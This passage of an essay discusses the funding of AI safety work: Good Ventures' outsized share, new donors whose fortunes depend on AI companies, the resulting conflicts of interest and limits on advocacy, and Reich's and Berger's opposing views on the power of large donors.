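Benjamin Todd estimated in early 2025 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many organisations received about 80 per cent of their budgets from it. A change in its priorities could end a line of work. Money from new donors should reduce that dependence. Berger said in July that he expected well under half of the new money to follow Coefficient's advice.

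But the new donors' fortunes all depend on the AI industry. A fall in the value of AI companies would reduce the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at the same time. It might also affect Good Ventures' founders, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although Pollard reports that the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. After FTX collapsed in 2022, many organisations resolved not to rely on one donor again, but having several donors with shares in the same two companies offers only limited protection.

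This funding also creates a conflict of interest. Many AI safety groups want stricter rules for AI companies or slower development, either of which may reduce the value of the shares that pay for their work. Even without pressure from donors, a researcher who hopes for a grant may choose a subject that won't offend them. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he did not think it had the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

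Advocacy is the work most likely to be underfunded. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so US law bars it from supporting political campaigns and severely restricts its funding of lobbying. Anthropic has said it will not use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The company itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this leaves the group dependent on a company it might want regulated.

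Individual donors face fewer legal limits. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, because they include work that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund. If the estimate is right, an extra dollar achieves more when it comes from a new donor than from Good Ventures, the field's main funder. The return on extra money then depends on who gives it as well as on the number of researchers.

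### Reich and Berger on the power of donors

Reich questions donors' right to decide so much, even if they spend their money well. He defines large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence" and says that such power deserves scrutiny instead of gratitude. Taxpayers subsidise the gifts but have no say in what the donors choose. In his example, Bill Gates sees a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decides to try the curriculum in American schools. Reich also gets ideas while exercising, but he doesn't have the money to put them into practice.

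Berger thinks large gifts are much like small ones. In both cases, a person tries to improve the world according to their own values and should not need the public's approval. He also argues that democracies neglect people who can't vote in them. For example, a malaria vaccine mainly helps poor people abroad, who can't ask an American politician to fund it and don't have enough money to attract drug companies.

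Reich accepts that philanthropy can do things that governments and markets do badly, especially long, risky experiments. He thinks donors should then present the results to the public and let legislatures decide whether to adopt them. He believes the danger grows when donors try to change public policy directly.

AI safety research is closer to Reich's model than to Berger's vaccine example, because its benefits would go largely to people who can vote. In his interview with Smith, Berger defended it by arguing that governments move too slowly and that companies should not regulate themselves. He said that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff, and that philanthropists could train experts whom regulators might later hire. Reich would presumably welcome that if the regulators remained free to reject the donors' ideas. This is harder to ensure when the money comes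 from the companies they regulate and most of the available experts have worked for those companies or accepted grants from their founders.
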